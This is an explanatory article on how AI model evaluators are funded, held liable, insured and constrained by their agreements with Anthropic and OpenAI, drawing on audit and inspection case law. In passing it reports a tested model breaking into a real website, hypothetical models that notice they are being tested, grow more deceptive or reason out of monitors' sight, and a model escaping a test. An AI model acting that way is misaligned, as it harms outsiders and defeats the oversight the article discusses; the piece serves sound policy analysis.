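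A public agency funded from the government budget does not get its income from the developers it examines, and it can require access to their models if it has the legal power to do so. Governments can also build real technical skill, as UK AISI has, though UK AISI has relied on agreements with companies for access. Anthropic's framework suggests that a government evaluator could eventually replace independent ones.

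But a government may want its own country's developers to succeed. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has shown little wish to slow the industry. An agency funded by such a government could come under pressure to reassure the public, while a government hostile to a particular company could press for unfavourable findings. Multi-year budgets and a right to publish would help, as would funding several outside evaluators, since ministers would find it harder to influence all of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but gave a related warning against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

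Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge lower premiums to developers that pass a credible evaluation. An insurer has reason to want accuracy because it loses money when an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe and loses customers when it wrongly calls one dangerous. Inspection and insurance have been linked before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, a group of safety inspection organisations that now test products from cars to medical devices.

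Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and each explosion did limited damage. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, and a very large catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer has no financial reason to distinguish between two catastrophes that would each bankrupt it, even if one is worse. Koivula and Tlaie accept that these risks are hard to insure because they are global, and that insurance would need strong laws on developers' liability. Insurance seems more promising for hacking incidents or fraud, where losses are frequent and smaller, than for a pandemic.

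Developers can give up some control before any of these systems is in place. Heron's developer could pay for an evaluation but let an outside body draw the evaluator at random from a published list. It could promise two years of access and computing, regardless of the first report's findings. A second evaluator, paid separately, could rerun a sample of the tests. The developer would still decide how quickly its staff answered questions, so the evaluator would also need the freedom to report any delay.

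## What should evaluators risk when they are wrong?

An evaluator with two years of guaranteed fees can give a developer bad news without risking its income, but its income is equally safe if its work is careless. If it wrongly reports that Heron can't assist a cyberattack and the attack happens, the victims bear the loss. The evaluator may lose nothing unless a court, a licensing body or its future clients penalize it.

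Many evaluators would work carefully even if they risked nothing, out of honesty and professional pride, but readers usually can't see how hard an evaluator looked. If an evaluator loses nothing by being wrong, its favourable statement could come from a thorough team or from one that ran a few easy tests. Readers can at least infer that an evaluator was confident in its work if it would lose a lot by making a mistake.

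### What an evaluator can lose

Evaluators already risk their reputations, but a wrong reassurance harms a reputation only if somebody discovers it. Developers quickly contest false alarms, whereas a hidden capability may not be discovered for years. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the Enron scandal, while the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were only fined $745,000. Scholl adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because they don't want the market to shrink further.

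That reluctance would also weaken the threat of taking away an evaluator's licence. The nonprofit Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with power to revoke accreditation. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risk, a regulator will hesitate to close one. It would be more likely to use a smaller penalty, such as suspending the evaluator from one field or making a second team repeat its work.

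A developer could sue its evaluator for breach of contract, though it has little reason to complain about an overly favourable report until something goes wrong. Outsiders could sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Customers might say they relied on the report, and victims of an attack might say a careful evaluator would have prevented it. These claims could be far larger than anything else an evaluator stands to lose.

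### A $500,000 fee and a $1 billion claim

Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for a bounded conclusion on Heron, and a serious attack using the model would do $1 billion of damage. If there is a 0.05% chance that a court makes the evaluator pay for all of it, the expected cost is 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000, which would take the entire fee and leave nothing for salaries.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator has $1 billion. METR's $71 million in new commitments would cover about 7% of the claim. A company with $5 million can lose only $5 million, so at the same odds its expected loss is $2,500, and victims would go uncompensated for the other $995 million. Unlimited liability could therefore drive away a large firm that can compensate victims and attract a small one that can't. A nonprofit might also leave, because its staff would fear losing the whole organisation much more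 than an expected loss of $2,500 suggests.

Much depends on whether evaluators must pay for every danger they miss or only for those they miss through carelessness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Heron has a hidden capability that would lead to the attack. Careful testing catches it 90% of the time, while careless testing catches it 50% of the time but saves the evaluator $200,000. So the chance that the capability exists and the evaluator misses it is 0.1% with careful testing and 0.5% with careless testing. Suppose also that courts always recognise careless work but wrongly blame a careful evaluator for half of the dangers it misses.

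| Rule | Expected liability, careful work | Expected liability, careless work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every missed danger, no cap | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | Care is worthwhile, but liability is twice the fee |
| Pay for carelessness, no cap | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | Care is worthwhile, but liability equals the fee |
| Pay for carelessness, up to $50 million | $25,000 | $250,000 | Care is worthwhile, and liability is 5% of the fee |
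| Pay for carelessness, up to $5 million | $2,500 | $25,000 | Careless work is more profitable |

A cap of $5 million, ten times the fee, would not make this evaluator careful. Careless work would save it $200,000 and add only $22,500 to its expected liability. The cap would have to exceed about $44 million before careful work became less expensive than careless work. The figure depends on these assumptions, but a cap many times the fee can still be too low to affect how an evaluator works.

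Few evaluators could pay $50 million from their own funds, so a liability cap that high works only with insurance. If an insurer expected to pay out $25,000 on average and charged double that to cover its costs and uncertainty, the premium would be $50,000, or 10% of the evaluator's fee.

An evaluator can also lower its risk by claiming less. Suppose four in five of the possible attacks would use fine-tuned copies of Heron, and the evaluator limits its conclusion to copies that nobody has fine-tuned. Its chance of having to pay falls from 0.05% to 0.01%, and its expected cost without a cap falls from $500,000 to $100,000. If the evaluator never tested fine-tuned copies, the narrower conclusion is also more honest. But it leaves nobody vouching for the fine-tuned copies, which pose most of the danger.

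An evaluator that fears ruin may go further and write that Heron "may or may not" assist attacks and that readers should make their own enquiries. That sentence can never be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. Evaluators may also exaggerate danger if they are penalized for missed dangers but never for false alarms. This would delay useful models, and readers would eventually learn to ignore warnings.

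A certificate of absence has no qualifications to limit the evaluator's liability. If the capability exists, the certificate is false, however carefully the evaluator worked. An evaluator that promised to pay if the certificate proved false would in effect be selling insurance, and in this example would have to charge more than $1 million for the risk alone.

### What did the auditors owe a lender?

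Courts have long had to decide what inspectors owe to people who never hired them. *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1931, concerned the accountants Touche, Niven & Co., who had audited the rubber importer Fred Stern & Co. They gave Stern 32 certified copies of a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. A Stern employee had entered more than $706,000 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors included them without checking.

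Ultramares, a finance company that nobody had mentioned to the auditors, lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies. When Stern went bankrupt, a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence. The Court of Appeals accepted that the jury could reasonably find the audit careless, but it overturned the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that auditors could otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court held that the auditors owed Stern care because they had a contract with it, but owed only honesty to lenders who might see the balance sheet.

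Honesty in this sense is fairly demanding. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and had added its opinion that the balance sheet gave a true view of the company's finances. According to the court, anyone who claims to know that something is true can be liable for deceit if it is false, even if they believed it. Experts who give an opinion can be liable if their grounds are too flimsy for them to have genuinely believed it. The court ordered a new trial on whether Touche had committed fraud by this standard.

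A test report consists almost entirely of facts that evaluators state from their own knowledge. If an evaluator writes that it tested Heron with the safeguards off, but nobody checked that they were off, it has claimed to know something it didn't. It is reasonable to make evaluators answer to every reader for such statements, because they can avoid the risk by reporting only what they checked. A bounded conclusion, however, is an opinion, and under the *Ultramares* rule an evaluator that honestly held it would not be liable to strangers for a careless mistake.

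Touche's defence was that it had examined a sample of about 200 invoices. The court thought sampling was very likely enough for ordinary entries, but not for this one. The seventeen invoices behind the invented sales had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers, and the auditors couldn't say whether they had looked at those invoices. An evaluator that read a random sample of Heron's transcripts, but ignored two runs in which the model did surprisingly well, would have a similarly weak defence.

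The New York court distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had certified the weight of a shipment of beans and given the buyer a copy. The weight was wrong, so the buyer paid too much, and the weighers had to compensate the buyer. They owed the buyer care because informing that buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". By the same reasoning, an evaluator hired to advise a named hospital about Heron would probably owe the hospital care, while one that published its report for everybody might owe each reader only honesty. This is awkward for AI safety because the public is the group evaluators most want to protect.

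Ultramares had lost money on loans, and Cardozo treated careless words differently from careless manufacturing that injures people. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what an evaluator owes someone hurt in an attack that Heron assisted. Such a victim would also struggle to claim that they relied on the evaluator's report, because they had probably never heard of the evaluator.

### The shipowner and the $85,000 inspection

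A developer that suffers losses after a favourable evaluation might try to recover them from the evaluator. *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, suggests that the developer would struggle. Sundance had converted a car ferry into a cruise ship. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a private body that inspects ships against safety rules, certified the ship in June 1984. Less than two weeks later, the ship struck a rock off British Columbia. It could have survived the flooding of two compartments, but water spread through two holes in an internal wall and through pipes that lacked valves. ABS had reported neither fault. Some people were injured, but nobody died.

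ABS had charged $85,000, and Sundance claimed $264 million. Even a 0.03% chance of paying the full claim would have meant an expected loss about equal to the fee. The judges took the difference between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that neither side had intended ABS to guarantee the ship, and said that the industry couldn't survive on such terms. They put the claim at 700 times the fee, but $264 million is about 3,100 times $85,000.

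The judges gave more weight to Sundance's control of the ship. Sundance was responsible for the conversion, repairs and maintenance, and hiring an inspector didn't transfer that responsibility. They compared Sundance to a truck owner who neglects the brakes and then sues the inspection service that passed them. Heron's developer is in much the same position. It trained the model, knows more about it than any evaluator and decides whether to release it, so it shouldn't be able to shift the cost of its own failings to a nonprofit that had four days to examine the model.

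This reasoning doesn't protect ABS against everyone. The judges said that the case would be different for an injured outsider who had relied on a certificate, and cited *Ultramares* as a case where New York's highest court had approved such a claim. That is misleading, because Ultramares, the plaintiff, lost on negligence and won only a new trial on fraud. In *International Ore and Fertilizer Corp v SGS Control Services Inc*, a later case in the court that decided *Sundance*, a dissenting judge read *Sundance* mainly as a failure to prove that the certificate had caused the loss. Evaluators would therefore be unwise to assume that a small fee is a defence in itself.

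### What should TÜV have noticed?

Patients who sued over breast implants made by the French company PIP had more success than Sundance. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and the design of the implants. It was acting as a "notified body", a private organisation that a European government has designated to check products against EU rules. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling many implants with an unapproved silicone gel since October 2002. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment.

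PIP went into liquidation, so patients sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation.

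National courts then ruled in different ways. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, held that patients had no claim through TÜV's contract with PIP, but MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) reports that the court recognised liability outside contract. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV of any fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, overturned that decision in 2018. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) later announced the first appeal ruling that found TÜV liable.

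The Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the finding of fault against TÜV and gives the clearest account of what it did wrong. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified its purchase records for the approved gel. The judges considered the mismatch between purchases and production an obvious warning that called for a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

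TÜV objected that the mismatch could be found only by comparing purchases, stocks and production in detail, and that it had no reason to do so. The objection is less persuasive here because TÜV auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of an audit. It would be a fair objection to many judgments made in hindsight, since the one revealing comparison is easy to pick out once the fraud is known.

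The Cour de cassation did not make TÜV answer for all the harm. The appeal court had ordered compensation on the basis that TÜV's failings let PIP sell certified implants from April 2001. But the fraud began only in late 2002, and TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. Because of this contradiction, the Cour de cassation struck out the award and sent the question of damages to another court, in Lyon. More generally, a careless evaluator should pay for harm that careful work would have prevented, but not for harm that occurred before it could have noticed the problem.

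Even modest awards can add up to an enormous bill. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a court ordered TUV to pay 13 patients an average of €16,555 each, or about €215,000 in total. A lawyer for victims told Le Quotidien du Médecin that there were 400,000 patients worldwide, who could claim €6 billion at €15,000 each. Cardozo's fear of an unlimited class of claimants was reasonable, although PIP's sales limited the number of claimants in this case.

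To meet a duty like TÜV's, an evaluator of Heron would have to notice warning signs and respond to them, but would not have to find every hidden capability. If Heron fails the easy steps of an attack but completes a hard one, or if its written reasoning includes a statement that it is probably in a test, the evaluator should investigate. If it runs out of time, it can report the anomaly as unexplained and withhold its conclusion, which takes few resources even for a small organisation. TÜV could likewise have refused to renew PIP's certificate.

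EU law also let TÜV visit without warning and demand any information it needed, powers that many AI evaluators lack. If an evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show, it can't fairly be held liable for missing the rest, but it can be held liable for signing a conclusion that its access didn't support. Developers who want evaluators to accept more liability should therefore expect to give them more access, and evaluators who accept less access should say so prominently.

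Product approvals have an expectation gap too. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, observes that people take the EU's "CE" mark to mean that someone has tested a product thoroughly, though many marked products have had no such testing. TÜV had approved PIP's system and design, and patients understandably took that as a judgement about their implants. If Heron's developer advertises a claim review as proof of safety, the evaluator should have to correct the advertised claim publicly, and the developer should be held responsible for the false impression.

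### When the test does the damage

An evaluator can also harm people with the tests themselves, as Irregular did in 2026 when the OpenAI model it was testing broke into a real website. That website's owner and Hugging Face were exposed because a badly isolated test could reach their computers, even though neither had relied on anyone's report.

The arguments for protecting evaluators from large claims are much weaker here. In *Sundance*, the shipowner bore the loss mainly because it controlled the ship, but an evaluator controls a test that it sets up and runs. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo worried about careless words spreading to unknown readers. He contrasted them with dangerous physical forces, and said that anyone who releases such a force has a duty to keep it "within bounds". A model that attacks computers is closer to such a force than to a careless sentence, although courts have not settled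 how far the comparison goes.

There is a good case for making the organisations behind a test compensate outsiders it harms, whether or not anyone was careless. The outsiders didn't agree to the test, gain nothing directly from it, and can't easily prove what went wrong inside someone else's systems. The developer supplied the model and may have built part of the test environment, so it should share the cost with the evaluator. Their contract can set each one's share, but the owner of the damaged website shouldn't have to wait for them to settle a dispute over it.

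Most of these losses should also be affordable. If one engagement in a hundred caused $2 million of damage, the expected cost would be $20,000 per engagement, or 4% of a $500,000 fee. A developer could sensibly require proof of insurance before giving an evaluator a version of Heron without safeguards. In return, the evaluator could require the developer to monitor the test and be ready to stop it. Neither precaution would help much if a model escaped and did damage on the scale of a national emergency. Tests that could plausibly end that way need physical isolation, and perhaps a government's involvement, because no fee or insurance policy would cover the damage.

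### Protection for evaluators who act in good faith

Evaluators can get into legal trouble without hurting anyone. To learn whether Heron will help with an attack, a tester has to ask it for that help, and the request may break the developer's terms of use or resemble an offence under computer crime law. A developer might also threaten to sue over an unwelcome finding. A "safe harbour" is a legal rule or a developer's binding promise that protects people from such consequences if they meet set conditions.

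Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton wanted safe harbours for outside AI evaluators, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some legal protection and established ways to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had looked for flaws in both software and AI. He told the workshop that AI had no equivalent rules on whom to inform about a flaw or when. If a flaw affects a model that many companies have built into their products, telling only the developer may leave those companies exposed.

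Evaluators working inside a company under a signed agreement need this protection less than independent researchers do. But they would also benefit from a rule that stops a developer from suing over an honestly held, properly reasoned opinion. Without it, the developer may sue them for being too critical, while victims may sue them for being too reassuring, so they have good reason to say almost nothing.

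The *Sundance* case shows how a safe harbour can go too far. ABS issued two of the certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where Sundance had registered the ship. Bahamian law gave people doing such work immunity for anything they did in good faith, so ABS owed nothing for those certificates, however carelessly it had inspected the ship. The rule made it easier for a small country to find inspectors, but gave them no financial reason to inspect carefully.

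Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection that would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. This would avoid what they call a "liability gap", in which the law shields both Heron's evaluator and any developer that passed an evaluation, and people injured by the model have nobody to sue. Scholl points out that Fathom's plan would partly protect developers from certain kinds of liability once an IVO certifies them. If the law does reduce developers' liability this way, it becomes much more important that the evaluator has something to lose if it is wrong.

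If a rule is based on best practices, someone has to write them down. TÜV appealed to its industry's auditing standards in court, but a court judging an AI evaluator would find few accepted standards to apply. It might have to decide what other competent evaluators would have done with the same access and time, and experts would disagree about that. Written minimum standards would make rulings easier to predict. They could also encourage evaluators to do only the minimum, so a safe harbour should still require evaluators to follow up warning signs that the standards don't mention.

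Whatever the standard, a safe harbour shouldn't cover false statements about which tests an evaluator ran, because then even a test report would be unreliable. It also shouldn't cover damage that a test does to outsiders, who would then have to bear the losses from the evaluator's experiments.

### Could insurers price the risk?

EU law on medical devices required notified bodies like TÜV to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the liability or did the inspections itself. In *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requirement didn't by itself give patients a right to compensation. A law for AI evaluators would have to specify who can claim as well as who must be insured. Otherwise, insurers could collect premiums for covering claims that courts would reject.

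To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often evaluators miss dangers, how often courts will blame them and how large the claims will be. A policy limit of $50 million caps what the insurer would pay, but the first two are hard to estimate because there is almost no record of claims against AI evaluators. If an insurer could only narrow the chance of paying the full limit on the Heron evaluation to between 0.01% and 1%, its expected payment would be between $5,000 and $500,000. A premium at the top of that range would equal the price of the evaluation.

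Claims may also arrive together and very late. Evaluators tend to use similar tests, so one new way of drawing out hidden capabilities could show that dozens of their conclusions were wrong. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997, and French courts were still ruling on TÜV's liability in 2024 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). An insurer that collected a premium in 2026 might not know for decades whether it had charged enough.

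Insurers have already asked some governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, so that companies know whether they have cover. An evaluator should also check whether its own policy excludes AI risks, because general cover for professional mistakes is worth little if it leaves out the only mistakes that could ruin the evaluator.

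Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays for the evaluator's mistakes. Making the evaluator pay the first $1 million wouldn't restore it. In the earlier example, careless work would then add less than $5,000 to the evaluator's own expected liability while still saving it $200,000. The insurer would have to charge careless evaluators more than careful ones, which it could do partly by testing them on models with planted capabilities and basing the premium on how many they find. If the careless evaluator's premium were $225,000 higher, which is the difference in expected claims under the $50 million cap, careful work would again cost less.

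Insurers could probably start by covering damage from badly isolated tests, where losses are relatively small and show up quickly. They could then offer limited cover for carelessness in test reports and claim reviews, because another team can check that work afterwards. Cover for bounded conclusions would have to wait for better evidence of how often evaluators are wrong, or for a government willing to share losses above a fixed amount.

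## What do evaluators' agreements with AI companies allow and forbid?

An evaluator's agreement with a developer largely determines what the evaluator can learn and what it can say afterwards, so an insurer deciding what to charge Heron's evaluator would want to read it. Where no law fixes those terms, the two sides negotiate them. When Anthropic announced its paid partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

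Evaluators and developers used to have less to negotiate. OpenAI describes its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which each team applied its own methods to a particular capability, such as GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work. Such a team needs a model, computing power and enough time. Evaluators' staff embedded at a developer may also see unreleased models, training data and internal records, so the developer has more reason to worry about what they publish and what they remember after they leave.

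### The argument over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

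The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. One proposal under discussion was to have employees watch the embedded teams. This might protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, since it now has agreements with both. Applying it only to individuals would restrict METR much less, though it has few people to spare.

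Some disputes are hard to avoid because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If Heron's developer invented a training method that made the model more capable and more deceptive, the evaluator would need to describe the method to explain the deception.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

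These replies are compatible with companies having a good deal of control. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly all of an evaluator's evidence is confidential, the company can use such a clause to remove nearly all the evidence from a report without changing its conclusions.

### Seven sets of terms

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the highest. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of the four organisations it announced on 16 November. The table compares what the evaluators examine and what they can see. A dash means no information.

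| Agreement | Question | Staff and time | Access | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Employees may share what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, outside the excluded categories |
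| Anthropic, middle tier | — | — | More than the lowest tier | — |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow topic, in SecureBio's case one chapter of a risk report | — | Limited | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
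| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | — | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
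| OpenAI and Goodfire | How models' internal workings change in training, and how to correct faults | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — |

Anthropic gives evaluators broad access with listed exceptions, while OpenAI mostly lists what each evaluator may see. This matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If METR's staff at Anthropic hear of a worrying internal document, they can generally ask a colleague for it unless it falls into an excluded category. Transluce would have to ask OpenAI to widen its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so the public would at least learn of a refusal.

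Anthropic's exceptions could still hide something important. Many safeguards depend on people or software reading the reasoning a model writes out. A new design that let Heron do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken those safeguards, yet it could be withheld as a detail of model architecture. An evaluator without access to such details would have to detect the change from the model's behaviour or ask whether the safeguards still work.

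At OpenAI, METR chooses its own priorities and experiments, but only within the largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Starting with the largest run is sensible, but this first phase could miss the worst behaviour if it arose in a smaller one. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

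Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but readers might still want to know whether talks could resume.

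All this is more than outsiders had in the summer. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face first got two days on its premises, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Transluce has six weeks, or about 30 working days, minus any lost to the winter holidays.

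### Who may talk to whom?

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

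Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

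If an engineer told an evaluator that Heron's monitoring had been off for two weeks in August, the evaluator would have to find the gap in the logs or ask the company to confirm it. This requirement is defensible because one employee can easily be mistaken, and a false accusation in a public report is hard to undo. But asking the company to confirm the gap may reveal who talked. An engineer who foresees this may keep quiet, and the evaluator then won't know to check the logs.

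OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said evaluators can get company statements about things they learn informally and can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This answers the complaint that certain conversations are impossible, but not the complaint that OpenAI will know about them.

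Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators, agrees with critics that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. It says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord asks for less than Altman promised, so the pilots may satisfy it without fulfilling his promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

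OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who is given access, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies can be expected to screen people before letting them work with unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports. That would be harder if OpenAI had to give written reasons for each rejection and the evaluator could publish them with the researcher's consent.

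### What can the company remove?

The second table covers payment, which METR doesn't accept for risk assessments, and publication.

| Agreement | Payment | What the company may remove | If they disagree | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | None | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval |
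| Anthropic, middle tier | — | Some information | The evaluator may challenge redactions publicly | Its findings, without approval |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | — | Anything, because it must approve the report | — | What Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | — | Confidential information, including evidence, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits |
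| OpenAI and METR | None | Confidential information, by OpenAI's standard practice | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce may appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee | A report on released models only |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | — | Some findings as the work goes on |

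Readers should be most careful with reports from Anthropic's lowest tier. If Anthropic has to approve a report before it is published, the public can't tell whether a critical report would have been published too. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work and may make mistakes. It could deal with mistakes by commenting on a draft and publishing a reply, without the power to block the report.

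Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The rule is useful but hard to enforce, because a damaging finding about an unreleased model will nearly always rest on confidential evidence. OpenAI could object in good faith to publishing that evidence, which would leave Apollo making an accusation it couldn't support publicly.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because some of the most capable models stay internal for months. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. Transluce can raise concerns directly with the committee, which it describes as independent. But the committee is part of the foundation's board, so no outsider settles these disputes. Beyond that, Transluce can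 only say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

According to Infobae, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because a bank can't choose its examiners from among willing nonprofits or end the arrangement when it likes.

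### METR's November report

Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence METR. METR's report on Anthropic, published three weeks later, shows how much information a company can withhold without silencing its evaluators.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, extreme capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared. METR asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon slow progress.

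In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the section on this risk in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. The section also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially. METR could reach these judgments by reading Anthropic's argument, but it needed the company's data to find out whether research had sped up.

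METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, computing used in training, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, counts of staff and code, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

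METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

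METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

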